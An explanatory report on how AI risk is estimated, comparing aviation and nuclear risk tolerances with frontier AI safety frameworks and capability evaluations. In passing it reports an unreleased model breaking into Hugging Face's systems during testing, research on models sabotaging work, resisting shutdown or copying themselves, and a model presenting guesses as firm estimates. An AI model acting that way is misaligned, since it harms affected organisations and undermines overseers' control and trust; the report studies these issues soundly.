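# The science of AI risk assessment, and why developers cite its immaturity when they decline to quantify risk

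## What a risk estimate and a risk tolerance are

AI risk assessment is the attempt to estimate how likely an AI system is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. Most of its vocabulary comes from older fields, such as aircraft certification and nuclear regulation, where engineers have quantified accident risks for decades. Developers of the most capable AI systems, usually called frontier systems, now publish policies for avoiding catastrophes such as a biological attack planned with a model's help. These policies rarely state how likely a catastrophe would have to be before the developer stopped. Developers often explain this omission by saying that the science of estimating such risks is too young.

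A risk estimate describes how often a harm will happen and how many people it will affect. A risk tolerance is a decision about how much of that risk to accept. When developers cite immature science as the reason they haven't stated a tolerance, they are explaining why they lack an estimate, not why they haven't made that decision.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses the definition of risk in ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many international product-safety standards. Guide 51 defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, which can be measured in deaths, injuries or money. The probability needs a stated period, since a 1% chance per year is a much higher risk than a 1% chance per century. A rival standard, ISO 31000, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which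 can be good or bad. That definition suits a company concerned about its own plans, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) favours the Guide 51 definition for frontier AI, because the main aim there is to protect people.

A risk tolerance is the most risk an organisation, or a society, will accept. Standards call it a risk acceptance criterion. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to state one. The better way is to put numbers on both probability and severity, for instance less than a given percentage chance per year of a given sum in economic damage. Where severity is hard to quantify, a developer can describe the harmful event in words and put a number only on its probability.

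### Absolute, residual and marginal risk

Much confusion about AI risk comes from people using the same name for different quantities. For example, suppose that without a certain AI model there is a 2% chance each year of a cyberattack that blacks out a large city. If the developer releases the model without safeguards, the chance rises to 3%, and with safeguards it rises to 2.4%.

The 3% is the inherent risk, meaning the risk before any safeguards are applied. The 2.4% is the residual risk, which remains after safeguards are taken into account. It is also an absolute risk because it is the total probability of the blackout, including the chance that it would have happened anyway. The marginal risk is the amount the model adds to a chosen baseline. Here it is 0.4 percentage points above a world without the model.

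Marginal risk depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found frontier developers using several, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. European transport regulators use a similar principle, under which a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. But a baseline that moves with each release can hide a rise in total risk. If ten successive models each add 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of a blackout, that chance goes from 2% to 6%, yet every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk.

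### The order of the steps

Risk management standards vary in detail, but Ziosi and colleagues reduce them to five steps: planning (which includes setting the criteria), identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. A risk tolerance is one such criterion, and the developer writes it down before assessing anything. In an example from Campos and colleagues, a developer commits to no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

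Next the developer's staff identify the ways the damage could come about. The model might find a flaw in the control software of a water plant, or help an intruder trick an employee into revealing a password. In the analysis, they estimate the likelihood and severity of each path. Suppose the total is 4% a year. In the evaluation, they compare this with the 10% tolerance, and the model passes. If the total were 15%, the developer would move on to mitigation, by restricting access or blocking certain requests, and then analyse the risk again.

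If the tolerance were 1% instead, the same model with the same estimate would fail. Further testing of the model would not reveal whether 10% or 1% was the right tolerance, because the tolerance expresses how much harm people are willing to risk in return for what the model offers. For the same reason, the tolerance is set before the risk is estimated. Someone who has already seen the 4% estimate can always choose a tolerance of 5%. Organisations may revisit their objectives as they learn more, and most standards encourage it, but that is different from choosing the tolerance to fit the result.

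### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

The best-known numerical tolerance comes from aviation. US rules require that any catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines this in its guidance to manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), as a probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight-hour. The rules allow less severe failures to happen more often.

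| Class of failure | Typical effect on people | Highest allowable probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

The one-in-a-billion figure rests on rough estimates. According to the FAA, British regulators derived it for Concorde and the British rules that followed. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight-hours and estimated that roughly a tenth of those came from faults in the design of aircraft systems. That gave a ceiling of one per 10 million flight-hours for all such faults together. Analysing every hazard jointly was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible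 catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the ceiling, or one per billion flight-hours.

So the limit applies to each type of catastrophic failure separately. Campos and colleagues treat it as the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents and convert it to one per 114,155 plane-years. If the British assumption of a hundred failure types holds, that rate is too strict by a factor of up to a hundred. At the limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would suffer any one type of failure about once in 330 years. If all hundred types occurred at the maximum rate, the fleet would have a catastrophic failure roughly every three years. The FAA warns that its figures are not accident-rate goals. Manufacturers must also do more than meet the limit. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer calculates it to be, and manufacturers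 cannot rely on a calculation if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

British nuclear regulators instead limit the yearly chance that a particular person dies. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) issued a draft revision of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) in July 2026. For accidents at a site, the draft puts the boundary of unacceptable risk at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for any individual, and the boundary of "broadly acceptable" risk at 1 in 1,000,000. Ziosi and colleagues mistakenly quote these two numbers as per plant-year. A plant with thousands of neighbours could keep each person's yearly risk below 1 in 10,000 and still have a much higher chance of killing somebody.

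In *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), put the yearly chance of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home at about one in a million, and of being killed by lightning at one in 10 million. The report also distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it, which people often confuse. Accepting a risk means taking it more or less as it is, while tolerating it means living with it for the sake of some benefit, keeping it under review and reducing it where possible.

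HSE added that experts alone should not make the final judgements about what is tolerable, since other people have to bear the risk. Who should make them is still disputed. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) blamed an overly conservative culture for disproportionate decisions and recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define the national standard. Ministers told the UK Parliament in March 2026 that they would convene an independent panel on the matter, and ONR (2026) intends to update its risk framework once it has the panel's findings. The dispute is about policy, and nobody involved expects better reactor physics to resolve it.

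### As low as reasonably practicable

The two nuclear limits differ by a factor of a hundred, and a risk that falls between them is neither ruled out nor automatically accepted. British law requires the operator to reduce such a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In ONR's wording, the operator may stop only when the money, time or trouble needed to go further would be grossly disproportionate to the risk averted. HSE traces the test to *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*, a case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that one must weigh the risk against the measures needed to remove it.

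Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of being killed by it. A new safety system would cut that chance to 1 in 50,000, averting 0.03 deaths a year, or about 0.9 over thirty years. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the system is worth £1.8 million. If it cost £2.5 million, an operator who refused to buy it would probably lose the argument, because the cost exceeds the benefit but not grossly. At £50 million, the operator would probably win. The test resembles an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, but gives extra weight to safety.

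The outer limits are there because weighing costs against benefits sets no upper bound on risk. HSE noted in *Reducing risks, protecting people*, its 2001 account of how it makes decisions, that a large enough benefit could justify any danger under such a test. It therefore treats a risk above the upper limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits, save in exceptional circumstances. Below the lower limit, HSE does not usually press for further reductions, although the legal duty to take reasonable precautions remains. ONR's draft also allows exceptions above the upper limit. A plant may keep running there if its operator can show that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term, and inspectors should then look for a plan to bring the risk down.

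### Two risks with the same expected toll

An activity might have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people and otherwise harm nobody. Another might kill exactly ten people every year. Multiplying probability by severity gives ten deaths a year for both. But over fifty years, the first has about a 95% chance of killing no one and a 5% chance of killing 10,000 or more, while the second is certain to kill 500.

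Individual risk is also the same in both cases. If the danger is spread evenly across a city of one million people, each resident has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from it per year. That is tolerable under the British nuclear limits for individuals, provided the risk is kept as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

ONR distinguishes them with a second set of limits, for accidents that kill 100 people or more. The draft sets the unacceptable level at 1 in 100,000 per year for a whole site, and the level below which inspectors stop asking for further reductions at 1 in 10 million. The first activity's risk is 100 times the unacceptable level. These limits don't cover ten separate deaths a year.

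ONR's stated reason is that an accident on that scale can have regional or national consequences, which a count of deaths leaves out. HSE also cited public attitudes, saying that people judge a danger differently when they dread it, do not understand it or could not escape it. It added that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however small the chance. The two risks also differ in how they can be measured, which matters a good deal for AI. A regulator can count ten deaths a year in the records and check whether precautions work, but has to estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance from a model of events that have mostly never happened. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the expected toll is a hundred deaths a year, and decades may pass before anyone discovers the error.

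Someone who cares only about the number of lives saved would object that money spent on preventing rare disasters might prevent more deaths elsewhere. HSE reported a version of this complaint, that fixed limits can push regulators towards unrealistic worst cases and buy safety at disproportionate cost. Either way, a regulator applying ONR's limits needs the probability and the severity separately, not just the expected toll.

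### Words, scores and numbers

Risk estimates come in three forms. A qualitative estimate uses descriptions, such as "unlikely" and "severe". A quantitative estimate gives a probability and an amount of harm, preferably with a range around each. A semi-quantitative estimate assigns numbers to categories. Touzet and colleagues cite the UK's National Risk Register, in which officials score dangers as different as pandemics and cyberattacks for likelihood and impact and plot them on one grid. Scores make it easy to rank a long list of risks, but they are poorly suited to arithmetic because an impact of 4 need not be twice as bad as an impact of 2.

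A risk estimate expressed in words can still be compared with a tolerance if the words are defined. The FAA defines "extremely improbable" both in words, as a failure that nobody expects in the whole operational life of all aircraft of a type, and as the one-in-a-billion figure. Engineers use both definitions, and the FAA generally considers a calculation alone insufficient for catastrophic failures because the inputs are uncertain. A developer that rates a risk "low" without defining the word gives outsiders nothing to compare with a tolerance. More analysis is not always the solution. HSE's procedure includes a point at which officials judge that they have enough information and decide, so that calls for more information do not become an excuse for delay.

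### Frontier safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for managing catastrophic risk from its most capable models. Early examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Thirteen more companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish their own. Campos and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025 and found no developer that had explicitly set a risk tolerance in either of the two forms they describe.

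Most frameworks rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger further assessment or stronger safeguards. A developer might, for example, tighten access once a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The threshold serves as a proxy for risk. Touzet and colleagues call capabilities sources of risk and treat a capability score as an input to a risk calculation. The number of deaths that follow from the pathogen ability also depends on how many people would try to use it, whether they could get the materials, and how well the safeguards hold. Campos and colleagues would derive the thresholds from the risk tolerance. In their approach, any two of the tolerance, the capability level and the minimum safeguard strength determine the third. A developer that publishes its thresholds and chooses its safeguards has therefore already accepted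 some level of risk, though outsiders mostly cannot tell what it is.

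## What developers publish in place of a number, and the reasons they give

A risk tolerance specifies a severity and a probability, but frontier developers usually publish only the severity. They replace the probability with phrases such as "sufficiently minimize" or "acceptable levels", and their own executives decide what these phrases mean.

Those phrases are compatible with very different levels of risk. Suppose a developer promises to sufficiently minimise the risk of an attack that kills 1,000 people. A yearly chance of 1 in 100, which means ten expected deaths a year, would fit that promise. So would a yearly chance of 1 in a million, which means one expected death every thousand years.

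Three documents show what Anthropic and OpenAI publish instead of a numerical risk estimate, and the reasons they give: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and *Frontier Governance Framework*, the last of which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union.

| Document | Harm it covers | Condition for going ahead |
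|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | The most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | Two senior officers find the risk assessment adequate, and the company explains whether the benefits justify the risk |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
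| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Harms including more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident | Residual risk is within "acceptable levels" |

None of the conditions in the right-hand column includes a probability. The harms also differ. An incident that killed 60 people would count under OpenAI's legal document but fall far below the threshold in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning of the words, and puts legal definitions with specific figures in separate documents.

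### Anthropic's move from fixed levels to Risk Reports

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the policy defined levels of model capability and the safeguards each level required to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels. It also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

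That first version included some numbers, but they applied to testing rather than risk. Anthropic's staff were supposed to use 1% of compute to draw out a model's best performance. They were also supposed to leave a sixfold buffer below each capability threshold, so that a substantial scale-up would not carry a model across it before the next round of tests.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both figures with general requirements in version 2.0 of the policy. It explained in the changelog that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" to predict with confidence how large the buffer should be. In notes on its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that staff had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It thought this posed minimal risk at the time but added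 that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

The larger change came with version 3.0 in February 2026, which separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. For some dangers, its commitments and recommendations differ little. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections or better ones, including filters on dangerous requests and controls on who gets exemptions from them. It expects these protections to satisfy its industry-wide recommendation, which calls for a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, but it does not say how large an increase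 would be significant.

For models that could automate AI research, the gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it promises is much wider. It recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that no user, including a team backed by a major state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse comprehensive logs of its AI development, assess its models' alignment and improve its internal attempts to break its safeguards. It says it cannot unilaterally guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

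Anthropic puts numbers on capabilities. It will consider its automated-research threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic explains that if progress normally amounts to a ninefold effective scale-up in a year, doubling the pace means two years of progress in one, or an 81-fold scale-up. In July 2026, version 3.4 added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools were merely maintaining a pace that would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

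Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months in place of fixed levels. For each way a catastrophe could happen, its staff must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. The report must also give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision.

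In the headings of its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic expresses likelihood in words, such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", and describes some expected harms as "low". Yet Anthropic says on its website that these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models".

The policy also provides for outside review. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had access to non-public data when it examined the August report's section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because a model can cross a capability threshold while its safeguards, or the limits on what it can access, keep the probability of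 harm small.

Version 3.4 was still the policy in force when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical capability, for example, if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

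The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, advises on the decision. Staff first test the model and report on its capabilities. If the model has crossed a threshold, they write a second report on the safeguards, covering how someone could still cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much residual risk remains. The group then finds the safeguards sufficient, asks for more evidence or recommends changes, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. This sequence resembles the one in the risk management standards, except that nobody has written down a level of residual risk at which leadership must say no.

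OpenAI goes further in its Frontier Governance Framework, where it says it estimates "the severity and probability of harm" for three groups of risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also says it will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. In its account of how it accepts risk, however, it gives no figure for "acceptable" and refers instead to capability tiers, safety margins and a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. As an example of its caution, it says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule that out.

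In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would change its approach. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that another model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) added that most of the document dated from December 2023 and that the company thought it no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI described the change more mildly in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), saying that it would "evolve" the framework and needed a broader approach that built on it.

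The episode shows that a capability threshold can affect what a company does even when the threshold isn't based on a risk tolerance. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August OpenAI applied its strictest security requirements to Astra, kept many Astra workloads paused until they met those requirements, and let some training and testing that already met them continue. It also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on hold. In the August announcement, OpenAI says it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity, and that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. These figures describe the safeguards, not the likelihood of a catastrophe.

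In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 1 September 2026, two weeks after promising changes, it classified Astra as Critical under the framework, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Later that month, it said it was working on another framework to codify the safety documentation it wants before frontier training runs continue. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described OpenAI's precautions at each stage, from sandboxes during research to protections against misuse after release.

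### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels, which are levels of ability at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In its February 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta instead started with a list of catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of a dangerous biological weapon, and asked whether a model would uniquely enable someone to bring one about. Both frameworks describe the harms in words without specifying an acceptable probability for them.

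xAI came closer to a numerical rule. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, it described catastrophic misuse as events with more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. It also set what it called a risk acceptance criterion, the term that standards use for a risk tolerance: in testing, a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests.

xAI's criterion limits how often a model complies, not how often people get hurt. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one. The yearly probability of a catastrophe would also depend on how many such people there were, how useful the answer was and what other obstacles they faced, so meeting the criterion does not establish that probability.

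### Doubts about the science

Developers have several distinct complaints about the science, and they are easy to run together.

The most common reason is that tests cannot settle what a model can do. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its safety framework, it said that the science of evaluating models did not give "dispositive answers" on whether a model had crossed a threshold. That same month, it had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Instead of relying on those assessments alone, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. Meta had similarly said in its 2025 framework that evaluation science was not robust enough to provide definitive quantitative measures of how risky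 a system is.

These complaints have some merit. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. In its frameworks, OpenAI also treats any single test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since people may later find better ways to draw them out.

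The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made the broader claim that risk quantification itself is at an early stage. This claim is the most relevant to why developers don't publish a probability, because even a perfect test of a model's abilities would supply only one input to a risk estimate.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, called safety cases "an aspirational north star". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. OpenAI said it would be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

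Some developers also cite immature methods as a reason to leave a risk out or give it less attention. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, excluded some risks from its framework because, it said, mature methods for assessing them did not exist. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if the capability can be measured, among other conditions. OpenAI said its accounts of how models might act autonomously over long periods, or copy themselves and resist shutdown, were "not yet sufficiently mature" for full tracking, so it put these capabilities in a separate group for further research.

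OpenAI still gives the capabilities in that group some scrutiny. For instance, if a model has reached High or Critical in a tracked category and can also act autonomously over long periods, staff must report on the safeguards against misalignment. Still, it is odd to scrutinize a danger less when less is known about it. Being unable to measure a danger is not evidence that it is small, and a cautious developer might take it as a reason to demand wider safety margins.

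### Competitors, and who should decide

Anthropic's main stated reason for its 2026 rewrite was what it saw as a collective action problem, which had little to do with measurement. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level whether or not anyone else did the same. Anthropic came to believe that a course that looks responsible for one company might leave everyone worse off.

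Suppose, for illustration, that one careful developer adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and two careless ones add 1 point each, for a total of 2.2. If the careful developer pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 2. But if its customers and staff move to the careless companies, and each of those then adds 1.2 points, the total rises to 2.4. Anthropic also worries that a developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It said that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

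Whether a pause would raise or lower total risk depends on how rivals respond, which is hard to predict. But even if the science of risk were perfect, a company could still refuse to stop at a fixed limit on the grounds that others would carry on.

Anthropic kept some commitments that depend on what competitors do. One applies if Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses its automated-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. In that case, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and delay as needed to get it. If all the competitors at that level can make such arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily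 delay. None of these commitments requires a delay in what may be the most likely case, a close race against at least one company with weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, and in April 2026 it amended the policy to make clear that it remained free to pause.

Another argument is that private companies should not decide how much danger the public faces. Anthropic thinks its industry recommendations would work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and determined which safety arguments were adequate. National regulation could provide this, with countries harmonising their standards of evidence. HSE likewise did not want experts alone to decide what was tolerable in nuclear power. For now, under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually decide.

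In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejects the common picture of AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He does not offer this as a reason for not stating a risk tolerance, and it would be a poor one. Nuclear operators can change their risks too, and they need a limit to know how far to reduce them.

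### Fixed baselines, marginal baselines and risk creep

Concern about competitors also affects what developers compare their models with. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of making a certain weapon using the tools available in 2021. The chance is 4% with a rival's current model and would be 5% with a new model. The new model then adds 4 percentage points over a fixed 2021 baseline, but only 1 over what is already on the market.

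OpenAI uses a fixed baseline for its biological and chemical threshold, which measures how much a model helps novices relative to unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. For self-improvement, it compares models with the productivity of its researchers in 2024. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a model could replace scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means.

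A fixed baseline guards against risk creep, the gradual build-up of danger through steps that each look small. In the earlier blackout example, an assessor would judge the tenth model against the whole rise from 2% to 6%, not just the last 0.4 points. But a fixed baseline shows little about what one company's decision would change. If the rival's model is staying on the market, withholding the new one lowers the novice's chance from 5% to 4%, not to 1%.

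Both companies therefore leave room for marginal comparisons. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that doing so would not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, which still set the minimum. Because "meaningfully" has no numerical threshold, a series of adjustments could each pass this test even if their combined effect would fail it. Even when OpenAI doesn't invoke this clause, its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient.

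Anthropic also uses arguments about marginal risk, but sets more procedural requirements for them. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is limited. If it finds that industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on a marginal argument to go ahead, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how that comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe the benefits it expects and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report.

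These rules would make risk creep easier to see but wouldn't necessarily stop it. Anthropic defines a marginal analysis as one that keeps in mind the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". To any one company, other companies' risks may well look unavoidable. But if three developers each treat the other two's risks that way, each can justify going ahead while nobody takes responsibility for the total. A limit on absolute risk would at least show when the total had become too high, though one company acting alone might not be able to reduce it enough.

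### How the frameworks score against risk management practice

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is the most detailed comparison of the frameworks. It comes from SaferAI, the non-profit behind Campos and colleagues' risk management framework. SaferAI's researchers graded twelve companies' documents on 65 criteria from safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, with a median of 18%.

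A score of 18% depends on which criteria the researchers chose and how much weight they gave each one, so it does not mean that a company has dealt with 18% of its risk. SaferAI advocates quantitative risk management, which puts a company that prefers qualitative arguments at a disadvantage. The researchers also judged what companies had written, not what they did, and a company could be more or less careful than its document suggests. For Anthropic, they scored version 2.2, which the company replaced in February 2026. The new version might score higher for its Risk Reports and lower for its weaker commitment to pause.

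SaferAI also found that none of the twelve companies had stated a risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. This finding depends much less on those choices, and a reader can check it against the companies' documents without accepting SaferAI's scoring. The policy Anthropic has since adopted does not state a tolerance in that form either.

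## Capability tests used as a substitute for risk

Developers that don't publish a probability of catastrophe still publish scores from capability evaluations, which are structured tests of whether a model can do something dangerous, such as design a way to obtain a virus. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards the model needs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies and governments rely partly on these tests for highly consequential decisions about releasing models, even though it can be hard to judge whether the tests are valid.

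The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety thresholds explains why the industry prefers capability thresholds. A limit on the likelihood and severity of harm addresses risk directly, but developers find it hard to apply because future risks are so uncertain. A limit on the computing power used in training is easy to check but a poor guide to danger. The Forum calls capability thresholds "a compelling compromise". This is an argument about how to measure risk, and a developer could still state a risk tolerance and use capability tests as its best evidence about whether a model stays within it.

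### From a threat to a score

In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Forum describes the usual procedure. Staff and outside specialists first write down how a disaster could happen. For example, someone with an undergraduate science degree might obtain, grow and release a virus. Then they list the abilities this would take and look for bottlenecks, the steps where such a person would probably fail without help. For biological weapons, the issue brief suggests testing whether a model can generate ideas, help acquire materials, help design the weapon, help release it, or do biological research on its own.

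The cheapest capability tests are sets of questions with known answers. Others have the model do a long task with tools, or have experts try to get dangerous help from it, which is called red teaming. The most expensive are trials that compare people working with and without the model.

The staff must also draw out the model's best performance, a process called capability elicitation. A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, so they often test a "helpful-only" version without the usual safety training. They also supply software tools and computing time, and let the model make several attempts. Finally, they compare the results with the threshold.

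If a new model scores consistently lower than one already judged safe, its developer may stop testing. Otherwise the developer tests whether the model can get people past each bottleneck in an attack. If it can get them past every one, the developer may simulate a large part of the attack from start to finish.

Capability tests work best for ruling out a danger. If an attack requires a skill the attacker lacks, a model's low score on that skill is good evidence that the model won't make the attack feasible. A high score shows only that the model may remove one obstacle to the attack.

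### How Anthropic classified Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, shows how a developer turns test scores into a decision. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones.

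Anthropic ran these automated tests and set a mark for "notable" performance on each:

| Test | Relevant threshold | Mark for notable performance | Mythos 5.1's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a pathogen, task 1 | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Planning how to acquire a pathogen, task 2 | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | Experts' average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
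| Designing DNA that evades screening by gene-synthesis companies | CB-1 | All five criteria met for all 10 pathogens | Met for 1 of 10 |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | 75th percentile of 57 skilled people | Above the mark |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | Score of a standard protein model | Above the mark |

Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross" the CB-1 threshold and decided to treat the model as having crossed it. It therefore applied its usual filters and access controls, along with security against theft of the model. Anthropic believes that these measures make the catastrophic risk low but not negligible, a judgment it reached without converting any test score into a probability.

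The model passed both automated tests for CB-2, but Anthropic decided that it fell short of the threshold. Anthropic regarded those tests as necessary but insufficient indicators and gave more weight to its red teamers' judgement. The red teamers rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists quoted in the results thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it a 0. Anthropic also said that the model rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes misrepresented published findings and presented guesses as firm estimates.

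Another exercise in the same document supports the opposite conclusion. Five teams, each with a biologist and a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three were generalists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise.

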